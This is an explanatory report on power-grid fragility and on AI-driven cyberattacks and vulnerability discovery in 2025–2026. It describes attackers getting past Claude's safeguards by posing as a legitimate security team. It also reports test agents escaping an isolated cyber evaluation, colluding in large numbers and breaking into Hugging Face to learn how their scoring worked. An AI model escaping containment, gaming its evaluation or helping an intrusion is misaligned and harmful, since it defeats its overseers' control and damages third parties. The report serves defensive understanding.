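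The federal energy regulator ordered the first enforceable standards in July 2026. NERC must submit them by 31 December, but according to PJM they will not yet cover ride-through. Separately, at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) in February, an engineer from the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, presented proposed ride-through requirements and a record of similar events since 2023. About 5,700 megawatts of large users were already operating under ERCOT's connection process, and another 17,200 megawatts had some form of approval. A rule that applied only to new connections could therefore still cover most of that demand if it came soon enough.

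A ride-through rule normally states how low the voltage may fall, and for how long, before a user may disconnect. That alone would not have prevented the loss in 2024, because a data centre might tolerate each dip separately and still disconnect at the third if its equipment counts them. The rule also has to cover repeated dips and, after July 2026, high voltage. It has to govern reconnection too, because 1,260 megawatts returning at once would upset the balance of supply and demand as much as the same amount disconnecting.

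Data centre owners reasonably object that staying connected through a severe dip could damage equipment or crash the computers. NERC accepts that ride-through can only go as far as the equipment allows. But the computers can run on batteries during the dip and return to the grid seconds later, as many did in 2024, so owners do not always have to choose between their own reliability and the grid's. PJM has dealt with a similar problem before. Wind and solar plants' settings once made them disconnect during minor disturbances, and in 2019 PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them.

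### Power swings during AI training

AI training can disturb a grid without any fault on a line. Thousands of processors working on one model calculate, pause to exchange results, and calculate again, so their power use rises and falls in unison. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that NERC has called these swings a "high impact" risk.

Suppose a training centre draws 100 megawatts for a second and a half, drops to 40 for half a second while its processors exchange results, and repeats this all day. A meter read every minute would show a steady average of 85 megawatts, but the grid has to absorb a swing of 60 megawatts every two seconds. On the example grid with 23,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, each drop would initially raise the frequency by about 0.07 Hz per second.

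That is small, but rhythm matters as well as size. Parts of a large grid can swing slowly against each other, like weights joined by springs. If a training centre's demand rises and falls at the same pace, it can make those swings larger.

Engineers can smooth the demand in several ways, each with a drawback. The simplest is to give the processors meaningless work during the pauses. In the example, this keeps demand at 100 megawatts but wastes an average of 15 megawatts, which raises the centre's electricity use by almost a fifth. A battery or a bank of capacitors wastes much less. It would need to store only about 6 kilowatt-hours, less than many home batteries hold, but it would have to absorb 45 megawatts during each pause and release the energy straight afterwards. Software can also limit how quickly the processors speed up or slow down, but this may lengthen the training. A crash of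 the whole training run is harder to smooth, because the demand may not come back for minutes and a small battery fills up in half a second.

None of the grid failures described here began with such swings. For now, the swings are a reason to require measurements and rate-of-change limits before a site connects.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal cut off more than 50 million people, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's first blackout driven by excessive voltage.

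The voltage on a grid depends heavily on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

The trouble began with two episodes of oscillation, in which parts of the grid swung against each other. Operators reduced exports to France and reconnected lines inside Spain. This calmed the swings but reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives this sequence, based on the panel's full report.

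| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation; operators damp them |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise as large solar and wind plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar power disconnect |
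| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Spanish rules had most solar and wind plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 at 50 megawatts, and none after disconnecting, even though the voltage was rising and the grid needed it to absorb more. Each plant that disconnected therefore pushed the voltage higher and helped cause the next disconnection. The second wave in Virginia was similar, except that customers disconnected instead of power plants.

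Spain's grid also had little margin against high voltage. Its rules allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 in most of Europe, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some disconnected at even lower voltages because their settings were wrong. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

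Operators still had shunt reactors in reserve, but they had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, partly because operators had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage. Once the voltage began to rise steadily, they had 57 seconds before the transformer near Granada disconnected, and another 22 before the two countries began to lose synchronism with the European grid. The panel recommends that reactors switch automatically.

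The automatic defences worked as designed, but they were built to handle a loss of generation, which makes a grid's frequency fall. They disconnect customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. In Spain and Portugal this could not correct the excessive voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to leave the lines even more lightly loaded. According to the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had also argued that inertia was not the problem, though it had an interest in the answer. The frequency formula is therefore a poor guide to this blackout, because voltage rose out of control before frequency collapsed.

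ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of oscillations, weak voltage control and generator disconnections. AI did not cause it, and The Sun Malaysia reported that the chair of ENTSO-E's board said nothing in the findings pointed to a cyber-attack. The panel's recommendations include checking generators' protection settings, monitoring oscillations more closely and sharing data between companies, and it notes that the technology for them already exists.

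### When the batteries ran down

Power failures reached the telephone networks more slowly. In Portugal, masts without backup power stopped working at once, and the rest began to use up their batteries and fuel. *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, reports that the batteries last two to eight hours and that the most important sites have generators.

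Demand on mobile networks rose as their capacity fell. *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, by the mobile operators' association GSMA, describes phone companies cutting energy use aggressively while traffic surged. When a mast fails, its users also move to neighbouring masts, so a power failure can set off a cascade of failures within the phone network.

The Portuguese regulator found that people on fixed lines had great difficulty reaching the emergency number 112 (Lusa, 2025). Calls still got through where at least one mobile network was working. This supports having separate networks, which Rogers' customers in Canada lacked in 2022.

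There is less evidence on payments. The Portugal Post's *Portugal's Internet and Phone Networks Caught in Power Grid Crisis* lists cash machines among the disrupted services but does not say how many failed or why. A card terminal needs both electricity and a data link, so it can stop working even in a shop with its own generator.

The telephone failures were also among the problems that slowed the grid's restart, according to Power Magazine. The grid operators' own voice links kept working, but those of local distribution companies and generators failed. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of backup for these links, independent of the public telephone network. The Spanish regulator CNMC (2026) describes a proposed rule that would require certain telecommunications sites to run for several hours without mains power. That would help in a short blackout, but parts of Spain waited 16 hours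 for power in April 2025.

### A loop with some links missing

Grids supply data centres, which host the software of banks, communications companies and, increasingly, power companies. In principle, a grid failure could therefore spread through data centres to power companies and back to the grid. Evidence exists for several of these links but not for the whole loop.

| Link | Documented | Only possible so far |
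|---|---|---|
| From grid to data centres | Data centres switched to backup power in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | A long blackout exhausts their fuel and stops the services they host |
| From data centres to grid | Voltage and frequency rose, and in 2026 high voltage drove out more data centres | A larger loss of demand starts a blackout |
| From grid to telephones | Masts failed in April 2025 as their backup power ran out | |
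| From telephones to grid | Failed voice links slowed the recovery in April 2025 | |
| From data centres to communications and banking | Amazon's outage of October 2025, a software fault, disrupted messaging and call centres | A power failure stops banks and telephone services in the same way |
| From data centres to grid control | | Operators lose hosted software they need during an emergency |

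The last link, which would close the loop, appears weak at present because control rooms still have few AI assistants and power companies usually keep language models outside their control systems. It would become stronger if engineers came to depend on a remote assistant for choosing remedies. A voltage disturbance might then cut off the assistant while they were responding to the disturbance, slowing their work when they had the least time. A power company can avoid this by keeping a simpler tool on its own computers, with its own backup power, and practising with it.

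## 2025 and 2026: Attackers who work faster and need less skill

An intruder who gets into a company's network still has to find the valuable systems, get past the protections around them and avoid notice. This can take skilled people from hours to weeks. In tests during 2026, AI models did this kind of work on simulated networks without human help, and from August of that year criminals and spies used AI tools against hundreds of real organisations. In most of the documented attacks, the attackers stole data. There is much less evidence that AI has helped anyone shut down critical infrastructure.

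### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 computers in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model being tested starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a chain of weaknesses that leads to full control.

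Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed them in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported 3 completions for GPT-5.5 and 6 for a newer version of Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In July, CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, published results from a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

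| Model | Weights | Completed the attack | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Never | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Never | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the completion rate. If a model succeeds at each step with probability q, independently of the others, it completes all 32 with probability q³². It must succeed at 96.3 per cent of steps to finish 30 per cent of its attempts, and at 98.4 per cent to finish 60 per cent. Real steps are not independent, since a model that gets stuck at a difficult point will often get stuck there again, but a modest improvement can still make a large difference.

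With only ten attempts, chance also affects the results. A model with a true completion rate of 45 per cent would score 3 or fewer about 27 per cent of the time, and 6 or more about 26 per cent of the time. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview is therefore weak evidence by itself. The average number of steps completed is more reliable because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

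AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Whether such an attack would damage a real plant also depends on protections such as a relief valve that works without a computer, and on whether engineers can take over by hand.

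Neither range had active defenders, and the tests did not penalise the models for actions that would set off alarms. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 per cent chance of triggering an alarm that defenders acted on in time, even an attacker who made no technical mistakes would finish only about 19 per cent of attempts. A faster attacker would do better, because defenders would have less time to respond before the attack was over.

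### A hardened network with no planted route

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional research company, with separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that blocks malicious activity. The designers planted no route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

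GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research section in all 12 attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both models tested their own hypotheses and built tools as they went, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

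Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, nobody monitored the network, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though not login credentials. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

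Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned that the result does not show AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

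A separate evaluation supports both parts of his view. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52 per cent for evading detection, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. If that result holds in real networks, the newer model's greater skill at breaking in has not made it harder to detect, and a company that watches its network closely still has a good chance of noticing an attack.

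### Task lengths that double within months

AISI also measures how long a task a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it estimated that the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that length doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

Length = starting length × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

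Other researchers found a similar pace. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten security professionals for comparison and estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, using results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI progress.

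The data behind these figures are limited. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, so the upper limit of its ability is unknown. AISI also capped the amount of text a model could process in each attempt, to keep results comparable between models. The results therefore understate what an attacker could achieve by letting the model process more text.

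Task length measures how difficult a task a model can handle, not how quickly it works, so a doubling does not halve the time a utility has to respond. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the same range, but one typically needed almost three times as long as the other. For someone defending a network, that difference in speed can matter as much as whether the model succeeds.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

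The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block dangerous requests and ban people who misuse it. These controls do not work on downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and users can also remove its built-in safeguards. The delay before open models match the best closed ones therefore gives defenders some time to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats this second comparison as weaker evidence because it relies on few cyber ranges, the simulated networks used for testing.

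If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, an open model of similar ability would appear between August and November 2026. Whether Kimi K3 counts as such a model depends on the measure. It completed the 32-step attack in July, little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and its developer planned to release the weights that month. But it succeeded in only one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

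Kimi K3 was also further behind at writing exploits. CAISI reports a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The leading models could take full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. An attacker who can make many attempts may succeed with an unreliable model, but only if the model can do the task some of the time.

Repeated attempts can be cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its ranges costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. But DeepSeek's model did not get as far on the 32-step attack.

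A few months is too short for many infrastructure operators. Suppose a water company needs 18 months to replace controllers that it cannot patch. If an open model with the necessary skills appears after 7 months, the company's time margin is minus 11 months, and if the model appears after 4, the margin is minus 14. The company would have to disconnect the controllers from the internet or protect them another way until the replacements arrived.

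Governments can use the same interval to repair their systems. Two British pilot schemes used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. That date is uncertain because AISI's results do not show whether open models will match the most recent jumps as quickly as they matched earlier progress.

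Attackers may not have to wait for an open model if they can get past a closed model's safeguards. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026), a commentary from the British defence institute, noted that most documented criminal use of AI so far had involved closed models. The delay of 4 to 7 months is therefore how long attackers wait to use a capability without a developer's restrictions, and some will find a way to use it sooner.

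### ARTEX and attacks on hundreds of targets

In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a program for testing the security of computer networks. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes how it works. The user names a target and a goal in ordinary language. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a series of actions, then divide up the work and change their plans based on what they find. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one from an outside company.

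The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI-driven program for security testing, since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* lists energy, telecommunications, finance and government among the targets. In some cases, attackers gained administrator-level access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The FBI also said ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and small groups run several campaigns at once.

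Three hours can be enough for a prepared company to stop an attack. Suppose its staff need 15 minutes to notice an alarm, an hour to work out what is happening, 30 minutes to get permission to disconnect the affected systems and 15 minutes to do it. That takes two hours, which leaves an hour to spare. But if the alarm goes off at 2 a.m. and nobody reads it until 8, the attackers will have got what they wanted by 5. ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic, so a company with a night shift has a reasonable chance of spotting it.

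Most known attempts have failed. CrowdStrike found that a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. That is a known success rate of less than 5 per cent. However, an attacker loses little from each failure when software carries out most of the attack.

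Attackers can also reach many companies through one supplier. In October 2026 a group that Microsoft considers aligned with China compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup and used ARTEX to try to get into the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. The security company Huntress found that the attackers had compromised at least 162 customers, or about 7 per cent. This resembles the common-mode failure at CrowdStrike in 2024, except that the attackers still had to break into each customer's account.

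In South Korea, an attacker combined ARTEX with agents running on Anthropic's Claude Code to attack three large banks, exposing the personal data of about 67,000 people. Police there arrested seven suspects in another case involving more than 90 organisations and 8.2 million stolen records. These thefts were serious, but stealing a bank's customer records does not by itself stop its payments.

The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remain available. Researchers at the security company Check Point found 1,608 installations exposed to the internet in November. The number of attackers could be lower, because some installations may belong to legitimate testers, or higher, because others are hidden behind firewalls. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, were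 the most common on the attackers' installations that the FBI analysed. For this tool at least, attackers seem to have moved away from the closed American models that dominated earlier reports.

### What AI did in individual attacks

People often call an attack "AI-powered" whether a model carried it out or an official merely suspects that it helped. The evidence for AI's role varies widely between cases.

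| Case | AI's role | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Did most of the work under human direction | A small number of organisations breached |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents carried out the break-in | Access to the production database |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Alleged without public evidence | Refrigeration failed |
| Binance, late October 2026 | Not established | Cryptocurrency theft of $6 billion |
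| British benefits department, November 2026 | Suspected by the government | Online services unavailable for days |

Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Knutsson reports in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to be a legitimate security team. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made the major decisions.

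The 80 to 90 per cent figure does not measure how much of the skill AI supplied. The attackers had built the system that directed the model, and a few human decisions may have mattered more than thousands of automatic requests. The model also invented login credentials and mistook public information for secrets. Anthropic had direct evidence of how the group used its model, so its account is strong evidence that AI can do most of the work in an intrusion, but weaker evidence that an unskilled person could have done the same.

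In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test escaped from it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had directed them to do so. METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. This is the clearest case of AI carrying out a real attack, but it began inside a leading laboratory, with computing resources few criminals have.

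The attack on French supermarkets had a physical effect, but AI's involvement is unconfirmed. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Iran had used a Chinese AI model, but that he offered no evidence and Chinese state media denied it. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that British meat suppliers' fridges also warmed up overnight because of hacks on software used by supermarkets across Europe. Shared software alone could explain how such a failure might reach several companies, whether or not the attackers used AI.

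Even less is known about AI's role in the theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to an NDTV Profit headline, but that does not show that the thieves used AI. An attack on a Mexican water utility in January 2026 did not breach its control systems, so it is not evidence that AI can disrupt a water supply.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions took online services down in November 2026 after detecting an attack, but benefit and pension payments continued. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this was not a completed forensic finding. ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* quotes Trevor Dearing, of the security company Illumio, who argues that the only safe option for an organisation unsure how far an attacker has moved is to "pull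 the plug". Shutting down services this way also stops the public from using them.

### Old weaknesses and human attackers

The security company Orange Cyberdefense found no attack run entirely by AI among the extortion cases it analysed. This is good evidence that AI has not replaced human extortionists, but weaker evidence that it isn't helping them. If a person chooses the victim and negotiates the ransom, the attack is not fully automatic, even if AI does everything in between. Investigators may also miss AI's involvement, since a command written by a model can look the same as one typed by a person.

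The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which caused services to fail. But it said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the AI tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. There is at least one reported exception. According to RUSI, Google described criminals in May 2026 preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw on a large scale, using an exploit that Google was highly confident AI had helped develop.

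These reports do not show how many of the attacks would have succeeded without AI. Criminals already had automatic tools that scan thousands of computers for known flaws, and they might have broken into careless companies with those instead. The FBI's three-hour cases show how fast an AI-assisted attack can be, but not how much time AI saved.

Standard precautions remain useful if most attackers still exploit familiar weaknesses. The NCSC advises organisations to remove unnecessary connections to the internet, watch for intruders continuously and fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. It also recommends taking internet-facing systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them. An office can often take an old server offline, but a waterworks that relies on an old controller may first have to find staff who can run the pumps by hand.

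## April to October 2026: Software flaws found faster than they can be repaired

The AI models that could break into simulated networks in 2026 could also find flaws in software. If developers use such a model first, they can repair a flaw before attackers know about it, which gives everyone who runs the software more time. But people still have to check each finding, write a patch and install it, and from April 2026 models found flaws much faster than people repaired them. In October, details of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by most websites, leaked before the patch was out. Governments in several countries took their websites offline.

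### From a private report to an installed patch

Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers, because publishing it at once would let attackers use it before a patch exists. The maintainers check that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is, then write, test and release a patch. Much of the software that companies rely on is open source, meaning anyone can read and reuse its code, and many of its maintainers are volunteers.

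The finder usually sets a deadline for publishing the flaw, since maintainers might otherwise leave it unrepaired for years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the usual convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that happens within the 90 days. Users are supposed to install the patch during those 45 days.

Attackers can start work as soon as a patch is out, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows what the maintainers repaired. AI has made this work cheaper. Anthropic's security team reported that Claude Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

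Patches take longest to reach operational technology (OT), partly because more organisations have to handle them. The flaws that Anthropic (2026) has published include a serious one in open62541, free software that industrial machines use to exchange data. A waterworks with this software in its pump controllers usually cannot install the maintainers' patch directly. The controllers' manufacturer has to build the patch into a new version of the controller software and test it, and the waterworks then has to stop the pumps to install it.

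Suppose the maintainers release a patch 14 days after the report, the manufacturer takes another 60 days, and the next planned stop at the waterworks is 120 days after that. The controllers remain vulnerable for 194 days after the report. If the finder publishes the technical details 45 days after the first patch, on day 59, attackers can use them for the last 135 of those days.

### What Mythos Preview found

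On 7 April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. After a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them in those two grades. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and communications companies (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

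By the end of July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. These are Anthropic's figures, and outsiders cannot check most of them because the partners were searching private code.

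The open-source findings are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a count for each step. The May figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard. The figures include findings by other Claude models.

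| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers repaired flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. By November the early reports were more than 90 days old, so the first reason no longer applied to them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

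The shortage of people begins before findings reach the maintainers. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce each flaw and write a report, but by November they had reviewed only one finding in six. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes the company as being "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them. This shortens the firms' queue by moving some of the checking to maintainers.

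### Are the findings as serious as they look?

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck doubts that the findings matter as much as Anthropic suggested. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he attributes 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of all those published in 2026, and finds that attackers have used only two of them. In Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, he counts only 217 marked as fixed, a third of the number on the dashboard.

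The figure of 0.5 per cent is weak evidence about the partners, because they can repair flaws in their own systems without publishing them. The low number of attacks may mean that most of the flaws are of little use to attackers, or that private reporting kept them secret until users had installed the patches.

Garrity also cites the ledger's 1,654 duplicates in arguing that findings left waiting are likely to be discovered by someone else first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, and normally uses "withdrawn" for one that outsiders already knew about. In all, 419 entries were withdrawn, for various reasons. The duplicates show that the original count was too high, but not that other people had found the same flaws.

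His strongest evidence concerns curl, a data-transfer program that is widely used by other software. Its maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from OSS Scanner. They rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity, but Anthropic's outside firms confirm 94 per cent of the findings they review. The two rates measure different things, because the firms also count real bugs that the maintainers will never repair. Curl is also heavily tested, so it may not be typical. Even so, if most reports to a project are wrong, its volunteers spend most of their time on flaws that don't exist.

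Reviewers also lowered some of Mythos Preview's severity ratings. By May, they had examined 1,752 open-source flaws that it had rated high or critical, and found that 91 per cent were real but only 62 per cent deserved those ratings. The totals therefore overstate the danger somewhat, but if the same share held for all 6,202 flaws with those ratings, more than 3,800 would still be high or critical.

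### How a backlog grows

A simple calculation shows what happens when discovery is faster than repair. Suppose people find 10,000 serious flaws a month and can repair 4,000. The first number is close to what Glasswing's partners found in their first month, and the second is an assumption. The backlog grows by 6,000 a month:

Backlog after t months = (10,000 − 4,000) × t

After six months, 36,000 flaws are waiting. Even if nobody finds another, repairing them takes 36,000 / 4,000, or nine months.

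If developers repair flaws in the order they arrive, a flaw reported after t months has 6,000t others ahead of it and waits 1.5t months. A flaw reported after 20 days waits one month, and one reported after two months waits three. Flaws reported later than that would miss a 90-day deadline, even though developers would be working as fast as before.

Raising repair capacity to 8,000 flaws a month would cut the six-month backlog to 12,000, which developers could clear in six weeks. Better sorting might help as much. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 monthly flaws were easy for an attacker to reach, developers could repair those immediately and still have half their capacity for the rest. The backlog would be just as long, but much less dangerous. Recognising the urgent flaws early takes skilled reviewers, who are also in short supply.

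Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's count of known patches for open-source software rose by about 100 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to repair the 4,458 reported flaws that had no known patch. This is an upper estimate rather than a forecast, because some of the flaws may never need repair and Anthropic misses some patches.

### Can AI write the patches?

AI that can find a flaw may also be able to repair it. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, and Anthropic's policy is to send maintainers a suggested patch where possible. Anthropic's product Claude Security scans a company's code and proposes repairs for people to review. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026), it also checks whether a later change has brought back an old flaw.

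Repairs have gone much faster where the finder controls the code. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used an Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A company can decide to repair its own program right away, while a volunteer maintainer has to judge a stranger's patch for software that thousands of others rely on.

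AI shortens only some of the steps in a repair. Suppose a repair takes 14 days, of which maintainers spend 4 writing the patch, 4 checking it and 6 testing and releasing it. If AI writes the patch in an hour, the repair still takes about 10 days. If the maintainers trust the AI's code less and spend 8 days checking it, the repair takes about 14 days again. If they skip the check, they may release a patch that hides the symptom but leaves the flaw in place, or one that breaks something else.

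Using a second AI system to check patches may be the best way to raise capacity. But if both systems use the same model, the checker may repeat the mistake made in the patch, which is a common-mode failure. Running the old exploit against the repaired program is a more reliable test because it doesn't depend on a model's assessment, although a different attack might still work.

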